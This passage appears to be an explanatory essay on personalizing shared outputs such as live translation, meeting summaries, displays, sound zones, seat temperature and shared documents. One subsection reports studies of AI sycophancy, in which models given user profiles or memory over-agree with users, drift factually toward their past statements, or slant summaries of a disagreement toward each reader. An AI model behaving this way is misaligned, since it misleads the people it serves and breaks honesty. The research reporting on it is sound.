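Assuming one second to think and the average lags from Google's test, Ana would wait $4.00 + 1 + 3.20 = 8.20$ seconds with the older model and $4.81 + 1 + 1.83 = 7.64$ seconds with the newer one. The actual wait depends on the sentence, since the lag on the last word of a question may differ from the average.

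Suppose Chloe could make her own translation slower and more accurate. Every extra second of $L$ would add a second of silence for Ana. Ana therefore has a reason to care about Chloe's setting, even if she has no opinion about what is good for Chloe. This means that preferences about delay in a conversation are not self-regarding.

Gestures and slides cause a related problem. Ana points to a price on the wall screen and says "este", meaning "this one". By the time Chloe hears the translation, Ana may be pointing at another price, or the slide may have changed. In a video call, the assistant could delay Chloe's picture to match her audio. She would then understand the gesture, but she would see everything late, including a colleague's raised hand. In person, the assistant cannot delay what Chloe sees.

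### One word with two translations

The listeners also need to know what the others mean by their words. This is part of their common ground, what people in a conversation take each other to know and to mean. Listeners who share one stream can usually assume that they all heard the same words, but that assumption may be false when each listener has a separate stream.

Ana announces that "o lançamento" will be on Wednesday. The word can mean "launch" or "release". Suppose the assistant makes separate English streams, and Chloe hears "the release" while Dev hears "the launch". Chloe takes it to mean the day her finished product becomes available, and Dev takes it to mean the public event. Later Dev suggests moving the launch to Friday. Chloe agrees, because she thinks the release will still be on Wednesday. Ana hears Dev propose a new date for "o lançamento" and Chloe accept it. Neither English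 translation contained an obvious mistake, but all three leave wrongly believing they agree.

A single English stream would prevent this confusion but would not help Emil, who needs German. Researchers have studied what happens when people who speak different languages have to agree on names for things, typically using referential tasks, in which one person describes an object or picture so that another can identify it. People who share a language tend to repeat and shorten each other's descriptions. "The tall jar with two handles" becomes "the tall jar", and the listener's use of the same phrase shows that both mean the same jar.

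Yamashita and Ishida (2006), in *Effects of machine translation on collaborative work*, gave referential tasks to eight pairs of people from China, Korea and Japan. The pairs communicated in English, their shared second language, and also in their native languages through a chat system with machine translation. With translation, they had trouble settling on common terms, for two reasons that the researchers drew from quantitative results and interviews:

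- *Translation was not symmetrical.* A word could change on its way there and back. For example, German software might render Ana's "lançamento" as "Veröffentlichung", and when Emil repeats that word, Ana might hear "publicação", meaning "publication". Emil has echoed her exactly, but Ana cannot tell.
- *Translation was not consistent over time.* The software did not always translate a term in the same way, so a shortened description might no longer be recognizable as the earlier one.

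Eight pairs are too few to estimate how often this happens. The comparison with English is still useful because both members of a pair had the same words in English, even though neither was a native speaker. A common version can therefore help people coordinate even when nobody in the group would choose it for their own comfort.

Adding a third language raises the number of translation directions from two to six. Yamashita, Inaba and colleagues (2009), in *Difficulties in establishing common ground in multiparty groups using machine translation*, studied groups of three, with one member each from China, Korea and Japan, and again compared machine translation with English. They concluded that listeners needed common ground with one another as well as with the speaker. To build it, listeners seemed to need to follow the exchanges between the speaker and the other listeners.

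This could happen in the launch meeting if Chloe asks Ana what "the release" means and Ana explains that she means the public event. That clears up Chloe's misunderstanding, but Emil, who heard a different word in German, may not realize the explanation concerns him too. Even if he works out what Ana meant, Chloe may not know that he has.

People can also misjudge where an odd phrase came from. *How Beliefs about the Presence of Machine Translation Impact Multilingual Collaborations* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2014) paired 32 native English speakers with 32 native Mandarin speakers who also knew English. In each pair, one person described a route on a map by typed chat and the other drew it. Half of the English speakers believed software was translating their partner's messages, and half believed their partner was writing in English. The researchers varied this belief independently of whether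 software was really translating.

The belief alone significantly affected how the English speakers experienced the collaboration. Gao and colleagues had expected people who believed translation was in use to blame the software for problems and think better of their partner. The experiment matters for separate streams because Dev might hear a clumsy sentence and think Bruno is confused, while Ana, who heard the original, knows he was clear. Keeping the original voice in the background, as Zoom does, at least reminds Dev that software produced the words.

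### Which problems better translation can solve

Both Yamashita experiments predate the neural networks that now do most machine translation, so they are historical evidence. Better software should reduce plain errors and could also remove the inconsistency over time. Google's developer page gives Gemini 3.5 Live Translate an input limit of 131,072 tokens, the small units into which a model divides text and audio. That leaves room for much of the earlier conversation, which a model could use to translate terms consistently. Google's published comparison of the two models does not measure whether they do this. It also scores one translation at a time, so it cannot show whether two listeners heard compatible terms.

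Some of the delay will remain however good the software becomes, because a translator who has not yet heard "semanal" can say "weekly" only by guessing. Better models may guess well, but a speaker can always end a sentence unexpectedly.

The streams have to be coordinated to stop Chloe from hearing "release" while Dev hears "launch". Both words are already good translations, so improving each stream separately will not fix the mismatch. The assistant could keep one list of terms for the meeting, with an agreed equivalent in each language, and use it for every listener and in both directions. It would then always translate the Portuguese "lançamento" as "launch", and "launch" as "lançamento".

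The list would be a joint output too. If Chloe prefers "release" and Dev prefers "launch", giving each their preferred word would bring back the confusion over the date. They need to share one word, or at least have a reliable way to know that their two words mean the same thing. The audio can still differ in language, voice and volume, but the choice of terms has to suit the group.

Even with such a list, Chloe cannot hear what Emil hears. The assistant could show her a transcript of his audio, since Google's model produces text along with speech, but Chloe does not read German. She would need a translation of the translation, which could introduce new errors. She also could not check his audio later in a recording of the meeting, because Meet's speech translation does not work in recordings.

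Zhang and colleagues tested a different way of letting people follow what others have said. In international teams, people who share a language often discuss the work among themselves before a joint meeting. Earlier field research had found that they tend to assume the whole team knows what they discussed. For the experiment, the researchers asked 20 groups of four, each with two native speakers of English and two of Mandarin, to choose a job candidate by instant messaging. The two pairs first talked separately in their own languages, and then all four talked together in English.

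In some groups, the pairs exchanged logs of their separate conversations before the joint meeting. Software translated the Mandarin log into English, while the Mandarin speakers received the English log untranslated. These groups rated their meetings more highly, performed better on the task and had deeper discussions than groups that exchanged nothing. The English speakers did not find the translated logs fully comprehensible, so even an imperfect translation was useful when it let people read a conversation they had missed.

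The logs may have helped partly by giving participants more facts about the candidates, and the comparison does not separate that benefit from the benefit of better common ground. The groups also held the final meeting in one language, and everyone read the same messages. The experiment supports giving people a record of earlier discussion before they meet, but it did not test whether they can coordinate as well when each hears a different version during the meeting.

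## Summaries of one meeting written for each participant

After the launch meeting, the assistant writes each of the four colleagues a summary. Delay was a shared problem in live translation, but here Ana doesn't have to wait for Chloe to finish reading. Bruno's summary can be 100 words long and Chloe's 800. As long as each colleague reads alone and cares only about their own copy, the summaries meet both conditions for splitting.

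### From a transcript to a summary for one reader

A summarizing system first has to break a long conversation into pieces. Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2023), in *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, built one that divides the transcript by topic, gives each topic a title and notes, and marks the key points and tasks. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, break the meeting into single facts instead. In their system, FRAME, a language model works in four steps:

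1. *Extraction.* The model lists the facts in the transcript, each with just enough context to make sense alone. "Let's do it then" might become "The team will launch on Wednesday".
2. *Selection.* It labels each fact as a decision, a task, an insight or context, and scores its relevance from 1 to 10. Decisions usually get 9 or 10 and minor background 1 to 3. About 40% of the facts survive.
3. *Outline.* It arranges the surviving facts by theme, with decisions and other high-scoring facts as the main points.
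4. *Writing.* It turns the outline into about 250 tokens of prose, or roughly 190 words, using only the facts on the list.

To personalize the summary, the researchers add a procedure called SCOPE between the first two steps. The model starts with a description of the reader's role, expertise and point of view, which it can infer from the transcript if nobody supplies one. It then answers nine questions about the reader, such as what they already know and what they are responsible for, and uses the answers to filter the facts. Because the filtering happens before the scoring, it can remove a decision that would have scored 9.

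The profile also affects the wording. Suppose the four colleagues agree to launch even though payments fail on some older phones. Chloe's summary might name the software fault, while Ana's might explain that some customers will have to pay by computer at first.

An earlier system from the same group also uses the profile to change the source material. In *Tell me what I need to know* (Kirstein, Ruas and colleagues, 2024), a model takes the reader's role and generates up to five questions about whatever the transcript leaves unclear. The system looks for answers in the meeting's slides and notes and inserts them into the transcript before summarizing it. For a meeting about a new remote control, one question from the user-interface designer's point of view was how people would change channels without a numeric keypad. A question from the marketing expert's point of view was whether consumers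 cared more about looks or function.

### How well the summaries suit their readers

The 2024 system wrote summaries of 125 staged business meetings, and GPT-4 rated them out of 5. The full method scored 4.51 for how informative the summaries were to their intended readers. A simpler version, which was given the reader's identity and all the documents but no detailed profile, scored 4.18. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper reports two scores for its most basic version, 4.00 in the main results and 4.54 in the appendix.

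Five annotators also compared SCOPE's summaries with those from two simpler prompts, which told the model to play the reader or to write for them. The annotators ranked the three summaries for each of 20 combinations of a meeting and a reader, and SCOPE's had the best median rank. They knew each reader only from a description, so the result is better evidence that the summaries fit the profiles than that they would help the actual participants.

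Asthana and colleagues asked seven Microsoft employees to bring transcripts of their own recent meetings and try two kinds of recap, a short list of highlights and a full set of notes by topic. Six found some highlights irrelevant to them, and four wanted to move the most relevant items to the top. Seven people at one company are too few to estimate how common these views are, but personalization is supposed to solve the problem of irrelevant highlights.

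These evaluations judge each summary for one reader at a time. Kirstein and colleagues designed their 2025 measure to test whether "a single summary satisfies a single target reader". *Information Satisfaction* (2026) similarly splits a summary into facts and checks whether each is relevant to a given reader's role and needs. Four summaries could all score well even if their readers came away with different ideas of what the group had decided.

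### Wording, omission and contradiction

Two people's summaries of the same meeting can differ in three ways. All three appear in the four readers' summaries of the remote-control meeting that the 2024 paper prints.

- *Wording.* Three of the summaries put the limit on production cost at 12.50 euros. The marketing expert's puts it at half the selling price, which is 25 euros, so the limit is the same.
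- *Omission.* Three of the summaries mention a possible touchscreen, but the project manager's does not.
- *Contradiction.* According to the user-interface designer's summary, that designer suggested making the remote control the lights at home. The industrial designer's summary credits the industrial designer with the same idea. In the excerpt of the transcript that the paper prints, the suggestion appears under the project manager's name.

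A difference in wording is harmless if both versions would lead their readers to do the same thing. "Launch" and "release" did not meet this condition in the translated meeting. An omission can leave a reader without something they need, even if every sentence in the summary is true. If two summaries contradict each other, at least one reader has a false belief. Crediting the wrong person with the idea for the lights may not matter much, since several people may have mentioned them, but naming the wrong person for a task could leave two people doing it, or nobody.

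Better models should make fewer contradictions. Omissions are different, because leaving things out is part of what a personalized summary is for.

### Ten decisions and four readers

Suppose the launch meeting ends with ten agreed items and the assistant shows each colleague the four that seem most relevant to them.

| Agreed item | Ana | Bruno | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The launch is on Wednesday | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
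| Chloe finishes the product by Monday | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| The price is 40 euros | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Ana talks to the press | ✓ | | | |
| The free trial lasts two weeks | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Bruno signs the contract with Emil | | ✓ | | |
| The first version will not work offline | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Chloe tests the payment page | | | ✓ | |
| Dev writes the help pages | | | | ✓ |
| Dev orders the leaflets | | | | ✓ |

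Each choice is easy to defend, and every item appears in at least one summary, but none appears in all four. One item appears in three summaries, four appear in two, and five appear in only one. Ana will talk to the press, but her summary doesn't mention that the product doesn't work offline. She may remember this from the meeting, but a colleague who had missed the meeting could not.

A cleverer selection could improve on this only slightly. Four summaries of four items have 16 places. If $k$ items appear in all four, they take up $4k$ places, and each of the other $10 - k$ items needs at least one place if it is to reach anybody. So

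$$4k + (10 - k) \leq 16,$$

which means that $k$ can be at most 2. The assistant could show everyone the same four items, but then six decisions would reach nobody.

Choosing items at random would do worse on average. Each item would have a 40% chance of appearing in any one summary, so we would expect $10 \times 0.4^4 \approx 0.26$ items to appear in all four and $10 \times 0.6^4 \approx 1.3$ to appear in none. A real system favours important decisions, which should increase the overlap, but still no more than two items can appear in all four summaries if every item must appear in at least one.

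### Whether a profile makes the text less accurate

The profile can also introduce errors. In their 2024 study, Kirstein and colleagues compared general and personalized summaries from four language models on a third of their meetings. GPT-4's factual accuracy score fell from 4.88 out of 5 for general summaries to 4.48 for personalized ones. Two of the other models also scored lower with personalization, and the third scored about the same. In the 2025 study, personalized summaries of recorded meetings scored one point worse on a five-point severity scale than FRAME's general summaries, for both invented content and omissions. For simulated meetings, the medians were equal.

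The pattern also appears in health information. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had several models write plain-language summaries of medical research, with and without information about the reader. When GPT-5.2 had a reader profile or examples from earlier readers, its summaries met between 49% and 55% of readers' requests for explanation, up from 33%. But its score for faithfulness to the source fell from 0.976 to between 0.923 and 0.952, and the factual-support score for explanations it added from outside the source fell from 0.642 to between 0.488 and 0.537. The checker looked for support in only five retrieved extracts, so some of the explanations it marked as unsupported may have been true.

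Chan and colleagues also tested 50 people without medical training, who scored higher on comprehension after questioning a chatbot and reading a personalized summary (9.83 on average) than after reading an expert's summary (9.03). The conversation itself may have helped, and the expert summaries always came first, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of personalization. Readers' ratings of the summaries barely correlated with how much they understood. An assistant that learned from Bruno's ratings might therefore give him summaries he likes without making them any more informative.

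An assistant's stored history of each user can also cause errors. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Misleads* that a model's factual answers can shift towards what the user said before. They had small language models play students and larger ones play teachers. Students whose teachers had access to a user's history were 10.5% less accurate on average than students whose teachers did not. It is unknown whether human students would lose as much accuracy. In separate tests, adding more history made the models' factual answers worse.

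#### Telling readers what they want to hear

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters a user without good reason. This could affect how an assistant summarizes a disagreement. If Chloe said the product was nearly ready and Ana doubted it, Chloe's copy might record that the team accepted her estimate, while Ana's might record that the team shared her doubts.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people and had models respond to accounts of personal conflicts. Adding a memory profile of the user increased over-agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but caused no significant change for GPT 5.1. The researchers also had models explain political topics, a task closer to summarizing. The explanations reflected the user's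 viewpoint more strongly only when the model could infer it. A meeting transcript may make this easy because it contains what the reader argued for.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that counted only agreement the facts did not justify. Placing a matching profile just before the user's message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference. The effect was smaller when a long, unrelated conversation separated the profile from the message. A long transcript might weaken it too, but none of these studies tested that.

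*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) reports more mixed results from nine models. Personalization made the models more emotionally supportive and more hesitant, but did not consistently make them agree with wrong factual answers. When given a user profile, models offering personal advice challenged users' assumptions more often, while models in a debate became more open to the user's position. Kelley and Riedl assigned profiles at random, which may explain part of the difference, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found little effect from profiles that did not match the user.

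None of the sycophancy experiments used meeting summaries, so they cannot show how often different readers' copies give slanted accounts of the same disagreement. They do give a designer reason to compare the copies for slant. Some models showed only small effects, which suggests that slant is not inevitable when a model uses a profile.

### When a summary stops being private

If Bruno reads his summary only to refresh his memory, an omission affects nobody else. But when the colleagues act on their summaries together, Ana's announcement to the press depends on what Chloe is building, and Chloe's deadline depends on the date Bruno has in mind. Ana then has a reason to care about what Bruno's and Chloe's copies contain, so preferences about the summaries are no longer self-regarding.

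Five of the seven participants in Asthana and colleagues' study wanted to edit the highlights jointly, so that everyone could see the changes and agree on the important tasks. One pointed out that a task may have to wait until somebody else has finished theirs. Another was wary of deleting notes: "I might delete something that is important to others."

Separate versions cause even more trouble when the summary serves as the minutes, the record a group uses to settle what it agreed. If Dev's copy assigns the leaflets to Bruno and Bruno's copy assigns them to Dev, the group can't use either copy to settle whose job they are. The colleagues could go back to the transcript, but they would then be using it, rather than the summaries, as their minutes.

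### A shared core with individual material around it

The remedy is for the assistant to write one list of decisions, with the person responsible and the date for each, and put it in all four summaries. The rest of each summary can differ, with technical background for Chloe and the points that matter to the press for Ana. In a system like FRAME, facts labelled as decisions or tasks would skip the reader filter, which would apply only to insights and context. Ana and Bruno need the list in Portuguese, so the assistant should translate it using the meeting's agreed glossary.

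The assistant should also write the core without a profile, since profiles often lowered accuracy in the studies above. Sun and colleagues tested a related idea inside the model, using a detector that suppresses the influence of a user's history when it seems to be distorting a factual answer. In one test on a small Llama model, this raised accuracy on factual questions from 17.2% to 75.2%, while accuracy on questions that needed the history barely changed, from 47.2% to 46.4%. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which companies usually don't give to outside developers, but developers can leave the profile out of the core's prompt without that access.

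The main drawback is length. If each of the ten items takes 15 words, the core is 150 words long, so Bruno, who wanted only 100 words in total, gets at least 50 too many. Ana and Chloe can still have the lengths they want, so separate versions are still much better than one common summary. Cutting the core to six items would bring it down to 90 words, but somebody would have to choose which four to leave out, and the colleagues might disagree about which ones matter.

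Asthana and colleagues' notes by topic covered the whole meeting and marked the key points and tasks. Some participants wanted those markers personalized, which would make the notes resemble a shared core, although a much longer one. Participants liked the context the notes gave them, but four found the longer text slower to check for tasks than the short highlights.

A mistake in the core reaches everybody. When Kirstein and colleagues checked 150 facts that FRAME had extracted, eight needed revision, some perhaps only for clarity. At that rate, a list of ten facts would need a correction about every second meeting. But all four colleagues would see the same line, so any of them could notice the mistake, whereas Dev would never see an error that appeared only in Bruno's copy. Someone also has to confirm the list before it becomes the record. If Ana and Chloe disagree about whether the group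 settled the price, the assistant cannot resolve that by giving each her own version.

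## Physical actions and shared rooms

The assistant can send a different summary to each of four people, but their meeting room has one wall screen and one thermostat. Light from the screen and warm air from the vents reach everyone, whatever they prefer. The equipment is the reason everyone gets the same screen and part of the reason they get the same temperature, and engineers have built alternatives.

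### Screens with a different picture for each viewer

A pixel on an ordinary screen sends much the same light in every direction, so Ana and Dev see the same slide from different chairs. Parallel Reality, a display made by the American company Misapplied Sciences, splits the light from each pixel and sends different colours and brightnesses in different directions (Perry, 2020). Dietz and Lathrop (2019), writing for the company in *Adaptive Environments with PARALLEL REALITY™ Displays*, say the display can place a viewing zone to within about 1° and update it sixty times a second. With a tracking system, a person's picture can follow them around the room.

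An error of 1° moves a zone sideways by about 17 centimetres for a viewer 10 metres away. At 30 metres it moves the zone by about 52 centimetres, which in a crowd could put it on the next person.

Delta Air Lines opened a Parallel Reality board at Detroit's airport in June 2022. The board can show up to 100 passengers at a time their own flight information, according to Delta's *PARALLEL REALITY™ unlocks simpler, personalized airport experience for Detroit customers* (2022). A passenger scans a boarding pass, a motion sensor follows them, and the board shows them their gate and departure time. Anyone who has not scanned a pass sees a blank screen. In December 2022, Hour Detroit's *Delta’s Parallel Reality Display Board* quoted a Delta manager's estimate that 1,400 to 1,500 passengers used the board each day. The estimate doesn't show whether they found their gates any faster, and Delta's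 phone app gave them the same information.

Flight information meets both conditions for splitting. Showing Ana her gate number doesn't limit what Dev can see, and neither is likely to care what the other reads. Slides could be split too. Dietz and Lathrop describe a prototype that shows captions to a theatre audience. Each guest scans a code on their seat and picks a language, and a guest who does nothing sees no captions. A display like this on the meeting room's wall could show Portuguese slides to Ana and Bruno and English ones to Chloe and Dev, but Ana could no longer point at a line and be sure what the others saw there.

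Augmented-reality glasses, which draw text and images over the wearer's view of the room, could do the same for any number of people. But Dietz and Lathrop point out that everyone would then need a compatible device running the right software. With a shared display, the venue buys the equipment and visitors don't need a device.

### Sound for one listener

Headphones are the simplest way to give people separate sound, and they solved most of the translation problem in the launch meeting. But they make it harder to hear the colleague in the next chair, so acoustic engineers have tried to create personal sound zones, in which people in one room hear different things from the same set of loudspeakers.

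The method relies on the way sound waves add up. At any one frequency, the sound pressure at ear $e$ is

$$p_e = H_{e1}X_1 + H_{e2}X_2 + \dots + H_{eL}X_L,$$

where $X_\ell$ is the signal sent to loudspeaker $\ell$ and $H_{e\ell}$ describes how the sound changes on its way to that ear. To play English to Dev alone, the system chooses signals that add up to English speech at Dev's ears and nearly cancel at Ana's.

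Every $H$ depends on head positions, so the right signals change whenever somebody moves. Jiang and Choueiri (2026), in *Stereo Audio Rendering for Personal Sound Zones*, trained a neural network to produce the loudspeaker settings directly from two listeners' positions. In their measurements, each listener's programme was about 10 decibels quieter at the other listener's ears.

A 10-decibel reduction leaves a tenth of the sound power, which people usually hear as about half as loud, so Ana would still hear Dev's English. If Dev then raised the volume by 10 decibels, the sound reaching Ana would be as loud as what Dev heard before. Free combination therefore holds only roughly, because a loud version for one listener rules out quiet for the other.

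How much leakage people will accept is also uncertain. Luo and Roginska (2025), in *The Impact of Varying Frequency on the Perception of Audio-on-Audio Interference*, asked listeners to rate interference between classical and jazz programmes. Earlier researchers' proposed thresholds did not hold across all frequencies, and high frequencies especially seemed to need their own. A designer therefore can't use a single figure such as 10 decibels to predict whether Ana will mind.

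Even when a listener sits still, small errors in the tracked head position can make the network change its settings, so the sound wavers. In *Neighbor-Consistent Neural Filters for Robust Personal Sound Zones Under Localization Uncertainty*, Jiang and Choueiri (2026) trained the network to give similar settings for nearby positions. With 24 loudspeaker drivers and two dummy heads, this reduced the variation by up to 61.8% and improved the worst-case isolation by up to 16.9%.

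A group at Penn State University instead used ultrasound, which people cannot hear. Two beams at slightly different frequencies curve around obstacles and cross at a chosen point, where they interact in the air to produce audible sound. Lucas reported in *Audible enclaves could enable private listening without headphones* (March 2025) that the group could send sound about a metre at 60 decibels, roughly the volume of speech. Using a dummy with microphones in its ears, the researchers confirmed that the sound was inaudible away from the crossing point. This method separated sound better than the loudspeakers did, but a metre would not reach across most meeting tables.

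### A temperature for each seat

People's preferred temperatures differ widely. *A Comprehensive Survey about Thermal Comfort under the IoT Paradigm* gives a standard deviation of up to 2.6 °C for people at rest, before accounting for differences in clothing or activity. If preferences follow a normal distribution with that spread, setting a thermostat to the average keeps the room within 1 °C of the preferred temperature for only about 30% of people.

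Heating or cooling each seat avoids much of this conflict. In the summer of 2016, researchers gave heated and cooled chairs to 37 workers in a California office. *Occupant comfort and behavior* reports that 96% were satisfied with their comfort, far more than is typical in buildings, though some of the difference may come from this office or these workers. The study also found that people often had different preferences under the same conditions, which is the problem the chairs are supposed to solve. In an earlier laboratory test, heated and cooled chairs kept 92% of the subjects comfortable over a range of temperatures, according to *Decoupling Office Energy Efficiency From Employees' Well-Being and Performance*.

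Personal cooling equipment can also make people too cold. In *Comfort, Energy Efficiency and Adoption of Personal Cooling Systems in Warm Environments*, He, Li and colleagues (2017) tested a small desk fan and a desk with water-cooled panels on 20 students in Changsha, a hot city in southern China. At 30 °C and 32 °C, the fan and the cooled desk together made conditions acceptable to more than 90% of the students. At 28 °C, the combination made many of them too cold. Each student had their own equipment but could not adjust it, and He and colleagues suggest that letting people control it might work better.

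In the meeting room, Dev could have a heated chair and Ana a fan, with the thermostat set somewhere between their two preferences. Both might then be comfortable at an air temperature that neither would choose. Personal devices can also spare people some awkwardness. *A Comprehensive Survey* describes a study in which people complained about the look and feel of heated and cooled clothing but liked being able to change their own temperature without imposing it on others.

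### When equipment makes a shared good divisible

A room's lighting, sound and heating are textbook shared goods, but each of these devices turns part of a shared good into something one person can have alone. Cowen, in *Public Goods*, calls a good non-excludable when keeping out people who have not paid would cost too much. Anything that lowers that cost, as encoding did for television, can therefore make a good excludable. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) draws this conclusion from an earlier article by Cowen and adds that institutions matter as well as technology, since a change of policy can also make exclusion possible. Harold Demsetz argued in 1970 that private firms can supply public goods efficiently if they can exclude people who do not pay.

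Excluding some people does not give the rest different versions, but the economists' point about cost applies to versions too. Let $g_i$ be the most that person $i$ would pay to have their own version instead of the common one. If the equipment costs $K$ to install and $c$ more for each user, the total benefit to $n$ people exceeds the cost when

$$g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n > K + nc.$$

$K$ is close to zero for desk fans, so each person can compare their own $g_i$ with the price of a fan, and nobody has to add up benefits across people. But most of the cost of a display like the one in Detroit is in $K$, so one passenger cannot buy a share of it, and somebody has to decide whether the benefits to everyone justify the expense. An office would have to agree to buy such a display before it could stop choosing one language for its slides.

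In He and colleagues' study, the fan cost about 6 dollars and the cooled desk about 240. At least 75% of the students said they would use each type of equipment if it were free, but if they had to pay, half would buy the fan and only one would buy the cooled desk. Those who wouldn't buy mainly cited the cost, though some also said they already had air conditioning. A shared system that is good enough for most people therefore makes everyone less likely to pay for a personal one, including people whom the shared system suits badly.

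The answers came from 20 students who had used the equipment for half an hour at a time, so the exact percentages mean little for other groups. Employers also face a different choice, because they may save on air conditioning if personal devices let them run it less. Raising the summer thermostat by 1 °C cuts a building's air-conditioning energy by around 7%, according to an estimate cited by He and colleagues.

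Whether one person's use affects another's depends on more than the equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of Bob and Sally watching the same film in a cinema. In principle her watching takes nothing from him, but she may block part of the screen by sitting in front of him, and whether her presence bothers him depends partly on his tastes. Likewise, a fan that keeps Ana comfortable might blow Dev's papers off the desk.

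### Who controls the settings

A house can have a separate lamp, speaker and heater in every room and still give its residents little choice if only one of them can operate the system. Geeng and Roesner studied this in *Who's In Control?* (2019), using interviews and repeated short questionnaires about daily life. Their 18 participants lived with other people in smart homes, where residents control devices such as lights and locks through software. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Most participants had brought the technology into their homes themselves, so the study provides less evidence about what the other residents thought.

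A parent may be the only person in the family who knows how to change the heating schedule, or the only one with the password. In the first case, a simpler control would let the others set the temperature in their own rooms. In the second, the parent has to agree to share the password, which may be what the family is arguing about.

People do not always want the same kind of control, either. Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026) found that good and bad experiences shape how people prefer to control their devices. They recommend that designers make it easy to switch between ways of controlling a home, and allow for differences between rooms and times of day. For example, each child could control a bedroom lamp, while the parents set a common schedule for the hall, which everybody walks through.

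### One body in one place

Some physical outputs cannot be split into individual versions, however good the equipment is. If two listeners sit so close together that their sound zones overlap, the same air would have to carry a programme for one of them and be free of it for the other. No loudspeaker settings can achieve that, so when Jiang and Choueiri trained their sound zones, they dropped the requirement of silence whenever the zones overlapped.

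The same limit applies to solid objects. A driverless taxi and its passengers can be in only one place at a time. Other parts of the ride can still differ between passengers. One car ventilation system, mentioned by He and colleagues, supplies cool air to match the needs of passengers in different seats, and passengers can listen to different music through headphones. An AI system that runs the taxi can give each passenger different air and sound, but it has to choose one route for all of them.

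The passengers could take turns. Suppose Ana lives 10 minutes north of the office and Dev 10 minutes south, and they share a taxi home. Whoever gets out first is home after 10 minutes, and the other after 30, because the taxi has to drive back past the office. If they alternate, each averages 20 minutes, which is fair over a fortnight. But each trip still has only one route, so one of them always spends 20 extra minutes in the taxi. Two taxis would get both of them home in 10 minutes every evening.

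Compromise can also work worse for physical actions than for text. A 300-word summary was a sensible compromise between Bruno's 100 words and Chloe's 800. But suppose a robot carrying the meeting table has to go around a pillar. Ana wants it to pass on the left, away from her desk, and Dev wants it to pass on the right, away from his. The average of the two paths runs into the pillar. Even where a halfway position is possible, it may suit nobody. If Ana wants the table by the window and Dev wants it against the opposite wall, putting it in the middle could block the door.

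More robots would help only if there were also more tables, because two robots carrying the same table have to take it to the same place. Even a second table would not help if the four colleagues want to sit around one.

Air is a less clear-cut case, because it does not have to be the same temperature everywhere. In the Californian study, temperatures varied quite widely across the building, even within areas under the same thermostat, so Dev could look for a warm corner. But the air in an open room mixes, so the assistant cannot hold it at 20 °C around Ana and 25 °C around Dev just by changing the thermostat. A wall between them would make two temperatures possible, but it would also turn one meeting room into two.

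### Choosing music for a gym

Background music played over ordinary loudspeakers has the same problem. Designers usually choose it to suit the widest likely audience, regardless of who is in the room. *MusicFX* (McCarthy and Anagnost, 1998) describes a system that instead chose music for the people present in a fitness centre. Members could influence the choice but not control it directly.

Each member rated every type of music from −2 (hate) to 2 (love). The software added 2 to each rating, to remove the negative numbers, and squared the result. It then added up the squares for everyone in the gym. If $r_{ij}$ is member $j$'s rating of music type $i$, the group's score for that type is

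$$G_i = \sum_j (r_{ij} + 2)^2.$$

The system did not simply play the type with the highest score. It picked at random among the leading types and gave those with higher scores a better chance, so the music varied. Imagine that the four colleagues are alone in the gym and that three types of music are in the draw:

| Music | Ana | Bruno | Chloe | Dev | Sum of ratings | Group score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
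| Rock | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 32 | 40% |
| Pop | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 26 | 32.5% |
| Jazz | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 27.5% |

If the software simply added the ratings, pop would come first, and nobody dislikes pop. Squaring gives extra weight to strong likes, so rock comes first even though Bruno and Dev hate it. A designer who cared most about avoiding misery would want a different formula. The random draw helps Bruno a little, because his favourite, jazz, gets more than a quarter of the selections.

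The draw is a way of taking turns, and as with the shared taxi, everyone still gets the same output during each turn. While rock is playing, Bruno hears it at full volume, even if jazz will play later. The patent *Member preference control of an environment* (McCarthy and Anagnost, 2002) extends the idea to lighting, temperature and décor, where the same would be true. Bruno can listen to jazz on headphones instead, but he would have no such option if the disagreement were about where to put the only rowing machine.

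## One document or reply that everyone reads and edits

The four colleagues share one launch plan, which is easier to split into individual versions than the room temperature set by their shared thermostat. The assistant can show Ana the plan in Portuguese, give Bruno a 100-word version and add technical notes for Chloe, all without changing the shared file. As long as everyone only reads, the four views can differ in language and length, but dates and tasks should match in all of them, as in the meeting summaries.

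Writing is harder to divide. Suppose Ana changes "quarta-feira" (Wednesday) to "segunda-feira" (Monday) in her Portuguese version. If the change stays in her copy, she has a launch date that nobody else is working towards. If it goes into the file, the date changes for all four. Let $s$ be the file and $\text{get}_i$ the function that turns it into person $i$'s view. The views are then

$$\text{get}_1(s),\ \text{get}_2(s),\ \text{get}_3(s),\ \text{get}_4(s).$$

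Each colleague can have a different function that sets the language, length and level of detail. But every function takes the same $s$ as input, so nobody can change the contents of the file just for themselves.

### Turning an edited view into an edited file

To carry Ana's edit into the file, software has to run the translation backwards. Database researchers call this the view-update problem, and Bancilhon and Spyratos (1981) explained why it is hard in *Update Semantics of Relational Views*. In their example, one table lists each employee's department and another lists each department's manager. A view combines the two to show only employees and their managers. Software can easily compute this view from the tables, but edits to the view can be ambiguous. If a user gives an employee a new manager, the employee may have moved to another department, or the department may have a new manager.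 If nobody else works in that department, both changes can produce the same view, and the edit doesn't show which one the user meant.

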